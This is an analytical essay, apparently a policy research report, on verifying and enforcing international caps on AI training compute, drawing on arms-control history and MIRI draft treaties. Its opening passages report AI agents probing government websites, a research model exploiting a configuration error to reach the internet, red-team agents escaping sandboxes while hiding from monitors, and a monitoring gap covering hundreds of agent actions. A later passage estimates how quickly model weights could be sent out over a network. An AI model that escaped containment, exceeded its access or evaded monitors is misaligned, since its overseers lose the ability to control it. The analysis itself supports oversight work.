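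OpenAI set a vaguer condition for its September pause, saying it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026). The article reported that OpenAI made the decision on 25 September, hours after disclosing how its agents had behaved on government websites. OpenAI later attributed the pause instead to a research model that had used a configuration error to reach the internet.

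Before resuming, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments. They found unknown software flaws, escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company repaired the weaknesses and concluded that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This finding is more specific than the one in August and a reasonable basis for resuming, but it is modest because it does not rule out routes that take some effort to exploit.

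OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, by its own count 11 days after the pause began. The pause must therefore have started around 20 September, about five days before the public heard of it. OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, three weeks after it happened, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had reported weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems from a pilot review, including one that could have kept hundreds of an agent's actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them that it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. If two states had agreed to stop training until both were confident in the safeguards, one state would likewise have had to rely on the other's unverified account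 of its fixes, with less reason to trust it.

Anthropic's latest delay also depends on its own judgment. The company moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January and will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its safety progress by then. Amodei said no particular incident prompted the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the day training starts, but it notes that Anthropic disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. The disclosure makes it more likely that a delay took place, but it does not show whether the company used the time well.

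### Why the conditions gave way

The table compares how long each restraint lasted before someone broke or ended it, and what outsiders could check.

| Restraint | Who judged the condition | What outsiders could check | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaiser's order on liners, 1915 | The submarine captain | Wreckage and survivors' accounts | 11 weeks |
| Sussex pledge, 1916 | The German government | Sinkings, but not plans | 9 months |
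| Test moratorium, 1958 | Each government | Large tests, but not small ones or preparations | 34 months |
| Protective reaction, from 1968 | Aircrews and their commanders | Bomb damage, but not who fired first | 3 years |
| Anthropic's promise to pause, 2023 | Anthropic | What the company published | 29 months |

In most of these cases, the party under restraint decided whether the condition held. Sometimes this is unavoidable, because a captain facing a ship that may ram him has no time to consult a neutral panel. It is much easier to avoid in AI training, where a run takes days or months. Under an internal OpenAI rule for doubtful cases, if monitoring raises the most serious kind of alert, staff have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that it is false. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. An agreement that halted disputed runs could set a similar deadline, as long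 as the people judging the alarm did not all work for the developer.

Ambiguous signals did the most harm when the opponent had helped create them. British merchant ships did try to ram submarines, and North Vietnam had made its radar harder to interpret. In a compute agreement, a developer that encrypted its job records or changed its software before an inspection, perhaps for innocent reasons, would create the same kind of doubt.

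Lavelle's case suggests a danger that better instruments would not remove. A government could keep a limit in its published law but tell its regulator or leading laboratory in conversation not to take it too seriously. Inspectors would see only the law. A drafter could add that "no instruction loosening this limit has effect unless it is in writing and the other party has received it." The clause would not stop a determined president, but it would give officials a reason to ask for the order on paper and prosecutors something to look for afterwards.

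The false reporting in the Lavelle affair came to light because a junior member of staff could write to a legislator outside his chain of command. The crew of the submarine that sank the Athenia had no such channel, and although they knew what they had done, the alteration of their log was not exposed until the Nuremberg trials. A laboratory's staff would need a similar way to report to someone outside their employer and, if the government was involved, outside the government too.

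None of this would have saved the Sussex pledge or the test moratorium. The leaders of Germany and the Soviet Union decided to stop complying and made preparations before they announced it. When leaders have made that decision, the wording of the condition matters less than whether the other side can see the preparations. Submarines under construction, bombs on their way to a test site and a new cluster of 100,000 chips are all hard to hide completely. A plan to retrain an existing model on chips that inspectors have already counted leaves much less to see.

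## Deciding that a breach has occurred and answering it

After officials detect a possible breach, they have to agree on what they have seen and then on how to respond, while the training run continues. For example, under an agreement with a cap of 10^25 FLOP and the procedures of the MIRI draft, either the United States or China could start a forbidden run on 10,000 hidden H100-equivalents that will take about 29 days. After a week, the other country's analysts notice a warehouse that draws 10 megawatts day and night.

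### From a power reading to a finding

The table shows how this case would proceed under the draft by Scher and colleagues. Where the draft sets no deadline, the last column assumes that everybody works quickly.

| Step | Who decides | Time allowed | Day of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts notice the load | The accuser's intelligence service | No limit | 7 |
| The accuser asks for an explanation | The accuser | No limit | 9 |
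| The host acknowledges the request | The host | 36 hours | 10 or 11 |
| The host explains the load | The host | 5 days from the request | 14 |
| The council approves a challenge inspection | The United States and China, by consensus | No limit | 17 |
| Inspectors enter | The host | 24 hours | 18 |
| Inspectors report | The inspection team | No limit | 22 |
| The council finds a violation | The United States and China, by consensus | No limit | 25 |

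That leaves four days to stop the run, and the host can easily use them up. It might say that the building holds a weather service's computers, and checking this would take time. It might also object to particular inspectors, since both the accuser and the host must approve the team. MIRI modelled the procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which gives a state up to ten days to explain itself, but MIRI concedes that even five days may be too long.

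The more serious flaw is the consensus rule, which lets the host veto both the inspection and the finding. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a version on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by two MIRI researchers, avoids this with a council made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states. Eight votes are enough to send inspectors, and no member has a veto. But the United States and China would both have to accept that other countries could send inspectors to their most secret sites, which is probably too much to expect.

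A quota of inspections that need no approval would suit two rivals better. In the first three years of the INF Treaty, each side could make 20 short-notice inspections a year at listed sites without the other's consent. Both MIRI versions also cap challenge inspections at 20 per country per year, but each one needs approval. If each party could use its 20 without a vote, the host would lose its veto and the accuser would still have to choose carefully. Twenty may be too few for a search, though. If the hidden site were one of 100 equally suspicious buildings, a year's inspections would have a 20% chance of including it.

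The host should have to disconnect the site from outside networks as soon as it receives the inspection request, because someone could otherwise send out the model in the 24 hours before inspectors enter. The drafts let officials watch the site and search people and vehicles as they leave, which would stop anyone from driving away with the chips but not from sending the model over a network. A connection of 10 gigabits per second could transfer the 800 gigabytes of a model the size of Llama 3.1 in about 11 minutes.

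Real cases have moved much more slowly than the one in the table. An opposition group exposed Iran's secret enrichment plant in August 2002. The IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005, and the first UN sanctions followed in December 2006. The board took only about seven weeks to reach a finding on North Korea in early 1993, because the country refused a special inspection outright, but the Security Council did not impose sanctions until North Korea tested a bomb in 2006.

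### Three standards of proof

Nuclear inspectors have had to define how much missing material matters and how soon they need to detect the loss. The IAEA's threshold is a "significant quantity", the approximate amount of nuclear material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. The agency bases its timeliness goals for detection partly on how long a state would need to turn the material into bomb components.

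| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7 to 10 days | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7 to 10 days | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium. The IAEA's figure is higher because it allows for losses in manufacturing. For plutonium metal, the agency's goal for detection time is longer than the conversion time, so a state could in principle have its weapon components ready before the inspectors were due to notice. The goals are a compromise between what would be safe and how often inspectors can visit.

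American officials have applied a test based on consequences to arms control. In 1988 Paul Nitze, an adviser to President Reagan, told the Senate that verification was effective if the United States could detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side its benefit. James Baker, as secretary of state, later added that verification should also reveal patterns of marginal violations. Under this test, a government could leave a single training run 10% over the compute cap unanswered but keep a record of such runs. But someone must decide which violations are militarily significant. This is harder to judge for compute than for missiles, because nobody can say beforehand what a model trained with ten times the permitted compute could do, whereas staff officers can estimate the effect of 50 extra missiles in a war.

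The legal standard is "material breach", which Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines as an unlawful repudiation of the treaty or the violation of a provision essential to its object or purpose. Because the second part of the definition depends on the importance of the provision, even a slight excess over the cap would arguably count. Drafters who want to exclude small excesses should specify in the agreement how large an excess must be to count, which Article 60 allows.

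Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, if one party to a two-party treaty commits a material breach, the other may suspend or terminate the treaty, in whole or in part. In a larger treaty, the other parties can do so by unanimous agreement, and a specially affected party can suspend the treaty between itself and the violator. Any party except the violator may also suspend its own obligations if the breach radically changes every party's position. Disarmament treaties are usually thought to meet this condition, and a compute cap probably would too. China has joined the convention, and the United States accepts much of it as customary law but has not joined.

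The convention's procedure is slow because a party has to notify the others of its intention and then wait at least three months, except in cases of "special urgency". Preparing to break a treaty may also not count as a breach. In 1997 the International Court of Justice held that Czechoslovakia had broken a treaty with Hungary when it diverted the Danube, but that building the works for the diversion had not been unlawful. Hungary had therefore acted too early when it announced the end of the treaty five months before the diversion. If an AI agreement forbade only the finished training run, a party that responded to preparations for one could be in the same position, so the MIRI draft is right to make an undeclared cluster a violation in itself.

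International law also allows countermeasures, in which an injured state withholds something it owes the violator in order to get the violator to comply again. Under articles that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, countermeasures must be proportionate and, as far as possible, reversible, and they may not involve force. The injured state must first call on the violator to comply, though it can take urgent steps to protect its rights. Stopping chip deliveries that a treaty guarantees would fit these rules well.

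### What a significant quantity of compute would be

The closest equivalent to the IAEA's significant quantity, which is 8 kilograms for plutonium, is the amount of unexplained chip time that could produce a forbidden model. For a cap of 10^25 FLOP, this is about 6.9 million H100-hours at 40% utilisation. The plutonium figure has stayed the same for decades, but the compute figure would have to fall as training methods improve. If they became three times more efficient each year, 2.3 million hours would be enough after one year and about 770,000 after two. Once a forbidden model has been trained, a single copy is a significant quantity.

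Such a number is only a proxy. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), one interviewee argued that the more concrete a red line becomes, the less it is connected to the feared explosion in AI capabilities. A former researcher at a leading laboratory called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Trustworthiness seems worth that weaker connection in a rule between rivals, because two governments can check a count of chip-hours together but would argue for months over whether a project was dangerous.

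The timeliness goal depends on how many chips the violator has. If noticing a run, deciding and acting take a total time T from its start, the largest cluster the parties can stop has

chips = cap / (0.4 × 10^15 × T)

with T in seconds.

| Cap | Stopped within 5 days | Stopped within 25 days | Stopped within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 5,800 chips | 1,200 chips | 80 chips |
| 10^25 FLOP | 58,000 chips | 12,000 chips | 790 chips |
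| 10^26 FLOP | 580,000 chips | 120,000 chips | 7,900 chips |
| 10^27 FLOP | 5.8 million chips | 1.2 million chips | 79,000 chips |

Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. A 25-day process could stop a training run on even the largest of these before it passed a cap of 10^26 FLOP, but with a cap of 10^25 FLOP it would be too slow for most of that range. A process as slow as the one for Iran would be too slow to enforce any of the caps in the table against a cluster of 100,000 chips.

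The parties could instead lengthen the breakout time by dismantling existing chips and the factories that make them. Scher and colleagues estimate that a violator might then need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against this in their draft because they think monitoring can work and because people would lose the use of existing models.

### Stopping first and deciding later

If a halt on suspicion required the host to stop all computing at the warehouse within a day of the request, the run in the example would stop on day 10, and the inquiry could then take weeks without helping the violator. The violator would keep a model about a third of the way through its training. To finish the training, it would need the same number of other hidden chips for another 19 days.

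*If Anyone Builds It* requires the operator of a declared site to switch off its chips when inspectors cannot get enough assurance about what the chips are doing. A party that discovers a run above the limit on its territory must report and halt it, and the run can resume only with the agency's approval. Neither rule settles what happens when a government denies that a hidden site holds AI chips. A drafter could add: "The host shall suspend computing at a challenged site within 24 hours. Refusal is a material breach." The accuser could then prove a breach by showing that the host refused, without having to prove what is inside the building.

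If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, a false alarm that idles 10,000 of them for two weeks would cost about $6.7 million. Ten such mistakes a year would cost about $67 million, which the parties could pay from a common fund. Buying one cluster of that size would cost about $310 million at the 2025 prices in the MIRI draft.

Lost money is the lesser harm from a halt, because the chips may be running a hospital's software or an army's logistics. A general will not switch off a command system because a rival has asked. A party could also abuse the rule to hold back a competitor. Twenty two-week halts in a year would close the competitor's main site for 280 days. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows its council to consider charging an accuser for an abusive inspection request. A compute agreement could go further and bar repeat challenges to a site that inspectors have cleared, unless the accuser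 has new evidence. Fear of abuse may be misplaced, since governments seem more reluctant to accuse each other than drafters expect, and no state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 28 years.

The confidence that an accuser needs depends on what it proposes to do. Let p be the chance that the accusation is true, D the harm that a response would prevent if it is, and C the harm that the response would do if it isn't. Responding is worthwhile when p × D is greater than (1 − p) × C, or

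p > C / (C + D)

If leaving a violation unanswered would do 100 units of harm (D = 100), a 1% chance of a violation justifies a halt that does 1 unit of harm. A bombing raid that would do 1,900 units of harm if mistaken requires 95% confidence that a violation has occurred. These numbers are illustrative.

### After detection, what?

Fred Iklé, an American strategist then at the RAND Corporation, pointed out in *After Detection—What?* (1961) that arms-control experts had concentrated on catching violations and neglected what would follow. A government considering cheating cares whether the victim's reaction will hurt it more than the violation helps it. Iklé doubted that world opinion would hurt a violator much. The injured country could rearm to cancel the violator's gain, but a democracy would first have to persuade its public and find the money, and some of its politicians would prefer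 to dispute the evidence.

Germany's rearmament shows that states may fail to enforce an agreement even when a breach is beyond doubt. In March 1935 Hitler openly announced an air force and conscription, both of which the Treaty of Versailles forbade. Britain, France and Italy condemned this in April, but in June Britain signed an agreement that let Germany build a navy 35% as large as Britain's, which also breached the treaty.

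The table sets out the possible answers to a compute violation, again with D = 100 and invented values for C.

| Answer | When it takes effect | Harm if the charge is false (C) | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publicity | At once | 5 | 5% |
| Suspending chip supplies and cloud access | Hours for cloud access, months or years for chips | 20 | 17% |
| Economic sanctions | Months or years | 50 | 33% |
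| Releasing others from the limit | As long as their own runs take | 150 | 60% |
| Sabotage | At once, if prepared | 300 | 75% |
| Force | Within days | 1,900 | 95% |

Publicising a breach is easy, but it may reveal how the accuser found out, and it stops a run only if the violator cares about its reputation. Cutting off rented chips works quickly against a developer that trains in another country's data centres. Refusing to sell new chips makes the violator's next run harder but doesn't stop a run on chips it already has. Of the two leading parties, the United States, together with its allies, can withhold chips and the machines that make them, while China can withhold rare earths.

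*What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence* (Scher, 2025) lists extra inspections, economic sanctions, visa bans and asset freezes as the usual measures, and mentions the UN sanctions on North Korea as a precedent. Scher notes that many countries have broken those sanctions but thinks that most comply, yet North Korea kept its bombs. *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer et al., 2007) counted about a third of sanctions campaigns as at least partly successful. Robert Pape re-examined an earlier version of that list in 1997 and counted fewer than one in twenty as successes. If sanctions prevent the harm only a third of the time, D falls to 33, and the confidence needed rises from 33% to 60%.

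Article 60 allows the other parties to be released from the limit, and naval powers once took this step on suspicion alone. In February 1938 Britain, France and the United States asked Japan, which had left the naval treaties, whether it was building battleships above 35,000 tons. Japan refused to say, and by the end of June the three had raised their own limit to 45,000 tons. Japan was in fact building the Yamato, of more than 60,000 tons. The decision took less than five months, which was short compared with the years needed to build a battleship, but parties to a compute agreement would not have that much time to spare.

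Releasing the injured parties from the cap is also a strange punishment if they agreed to it because they think large models are dangerous, since it results in two dangerous models instead of one. It also threatens the two sides unequally. If American laboratories have 16 times as much compute as Chinese ones, they could match a secret Chinese run much faster than it was done, while China could do little to match an American one. A more limited clause would allow each injured party one run of the same size as the violator's, under inspection, and then restore the cap.

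Sabotage and force can be fast enough to stop a breach, but their record against nuclear programmes is mixed. The Stuxnet computer worm, which the United States and Israel reportedly built, destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges, but Iran replaced them within months. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq began a larger programme in secret. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA soon after Israeli and American air strikes in 2025, and the agency's inspectors could then no longer verify its enriched uranium. An AI developer could recover even more easily. If it saves a copy of the model at another site every day, a strike on day 20 of training destroys the chips and at most one day of progress.

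### MIRI's enforcement articles

Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the council can respond to a violation by ordering more monitoring, making the violator give up chips, calling for sanctions, or recommending "Protective Actions". These include cyberattacks on AI projects, seizing chips and military strikes on data centres. A state that takes a Protective Action must publish its purpose, the activities and equipment it is targeting, and the conditions under which it will stop. It may not use the action to annex territory or change a government. The other parties promise not to treat the action as aggression or retaliate against it.

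MIRI made the threat of force explicit because it thinks a clear threat deters better than an implied one. However, its draft makes inspections harder to authorize than attacks. Sending inspectors requires the council's consensus, but any single party may launch a Protective Action if it has "credible evidence" that somebody is working towards superintelligence in breach of the agreement. The council reviews the action only afterwards, and an attacker that is one of its two members can veto the finding. A government that cannot get an inspection approved therefore has a legal argument for bombing the site. Letting each party inspect without a vote would remove most of that problem, and the draft could also make a refused inspection a condition for any use of force.

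The draft makes these actions a last resort, after trade and asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council, except in emergencies and time-sensitive situations. Almost every case is time-sensitive when a training run ends in 29 days. The Security Council would be little help against either leading party, since both have a veto.

"Credible evidence" is also a low standard for an air strike, and *If Anyone Builds It* lowers the standard further. In that version, unauthorised AI development beyond the training limits counts as an attempt to build superintelligence. A company that trained a model with 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a thirtieth of the compute used to train Llama 3.1, would meet the definition. The requirement that actions be necessary and proportionate should rule out a strike in such a case, but the attacker would be the first to judge whether a strike met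 that requirement.

The legal basis is doubtful too. MIRI relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which applies "if an armed attack occurs". Many governments accept that a state may act against an imminent attack, but training a model is not an attack, and the danger may be months or years away. Israel made a similar argument for bombing Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and the Security Council unanimously condemned the raid. It is also hard to believe that a nuclear power would honour a promise not to retaliate after an attack on its data centre. The articles are more credible against a small state or a private group than against the two countries whose restraint matters most.

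### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Some strategists think threats of sabotage can restrain the great powers without a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that no great power could let a rival build superintelligence, because the rival could use it to dominate everyone else or might lose control of it and get everyone killed. They expect other states to sabotage any such project, first covertly, then with open cyberattacks and finally by striking data centres. Because each state expects this, no state would openly try to build superintelligence. They call the result mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, and believe the conditions for it largely exist already. To keep it stable, they propose that governments tell each other how they would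 escalate, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see what happens inside them.

MAIM resembles nuclear deterrence less than its name suggests. A nuclear power retaliates after an unmistakable attack, whereas under MAIM a state has to strike first, based on its own estimate of how far a rival has got. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that such progress is harder to observe than Hendrycks and his co-authors acknowledge. A state could miss the signs and fail to strike in time, or misread them and attack a harmless project. If a country watches ten large foreign projects and has a 2% chance each year of mistaking each one for a bid for superintelligence, the chance of at least one such mistake over five years is about 64%.

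States also don't know where each other's red lines are, as *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) points out. The the paper also raises the question of whether AI companies and their scientists would be lawful targets in a war if armies depended on their models. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* notes that great powers facing a threatening shift in power have sometimes started preventive wars. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), covert sabotage may stop working as projects become more secure. The threat would then rest on missiles alone, which the paper describes as dangerously unstable.

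Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that capable states would probably threaten sabotage whether or not anybody recommended it, and that the right measures can make this impulse stabilising. This is plausible, since a government that believed a rival was weeks away from permanent dominance would be unlikely to limit itself to diplomacy. *Against racing to AGI* also finds that mutual deterrence has an advantage over an arms race, because it slows both sides down instead of speeding them up. But the reply shows only that threats are likely, not that they would be accurate or stay below the level of war.

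A compute agreement would also require most of MAIM's stabilising measures, above all letting rivals see into data centres. With inspections and a fixed cap, a government that threatened sabotage would at least know what to look for, and its rival would know what to avoid. Without them, MAIM has no agreed trigger for sabotage. MAIM may explain why a great power would take an agreement seriously, but it is a poor substitute for one.

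### States that stay out or leave

A treaty cannot bind a state that has not accepted it. Scher and colleagues think an agreement between the United States and China alone would probably last only a couple of years before the next country caught up. They count on the two countries to bring in nearly everyone else. The main incentive to join is access to hardware. In the version proposed in *If Anyone Builds It*, only parties may own or operate the chips that need supervision.

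Withholding chips from countries outside the agreement works as long as they need the parties' chips and have not stockpiled them. It would be weak against a country that bought 50,000 chips before the agreement took effect and then declined to join. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty probably kept the number of nuclear states down, but India, Pakistan and Israel built bombs outside it. MIRI proposes responding to such a country with sanctions and then Protective Actions. A coalition that included both the United States and China could put great pressure on almost any third state, because neither would protect it. If the two quarreled, outsiders would quickly gain one of them as a protector.

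Withdrawal is harder to prevent. Most arms treaties let a party withdraw if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, usually with three to twelve months' notice. MIRI's proposal keeps this right, with twelve months' notice, but unusually requires the departing state to surrender or disable all its large chip clusters and chip-making machines during that year. The state remains subject to Protective Actions after it leaves, so on paper it cannot withdraw and then train.

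A government that wanted to leave in order to train would not hand over its chips. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1993, suspended the announcement a day before it took effect, and claimed in 2003 that it needed to give only one more day's notice to leave. Scher and colleagues concede that the penalties did not stop North Korea's programme. A government that had expelled the inspectors could also do more than 10^27 FLOP in a year with 100,000 H100s.

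Three stronger devices have been proposed. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently disable the other's clusters, keep important data centres in third countries that could seize them, or make chips that stop working unless several parties keep renewing the chips' licences. The switches would be a tempting target for hackers, and few governments would give a rival the power to shut down their economy's computers in a crisis. Third countries would come under pressure from both sides.

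Licences seem the most promising of these devices because they put a limit on breakout that the parties can calculate. If a licence lasts 30 days and the other parties stop renewing it when a state expels the inspectors, 10,000 chips can do about 10^25 FLOP before they stop working, and 100,000 can do about 10^26. A seven-day licence would cut these amounts by about three-quarters. The locks would have to withstand attacks by a government's best engineers, and older chips do not have such locks. Each party would also depend on its rivals to keep its own chips running, so renewal would have to be automatic unless inspectors had reported that they were refused access.
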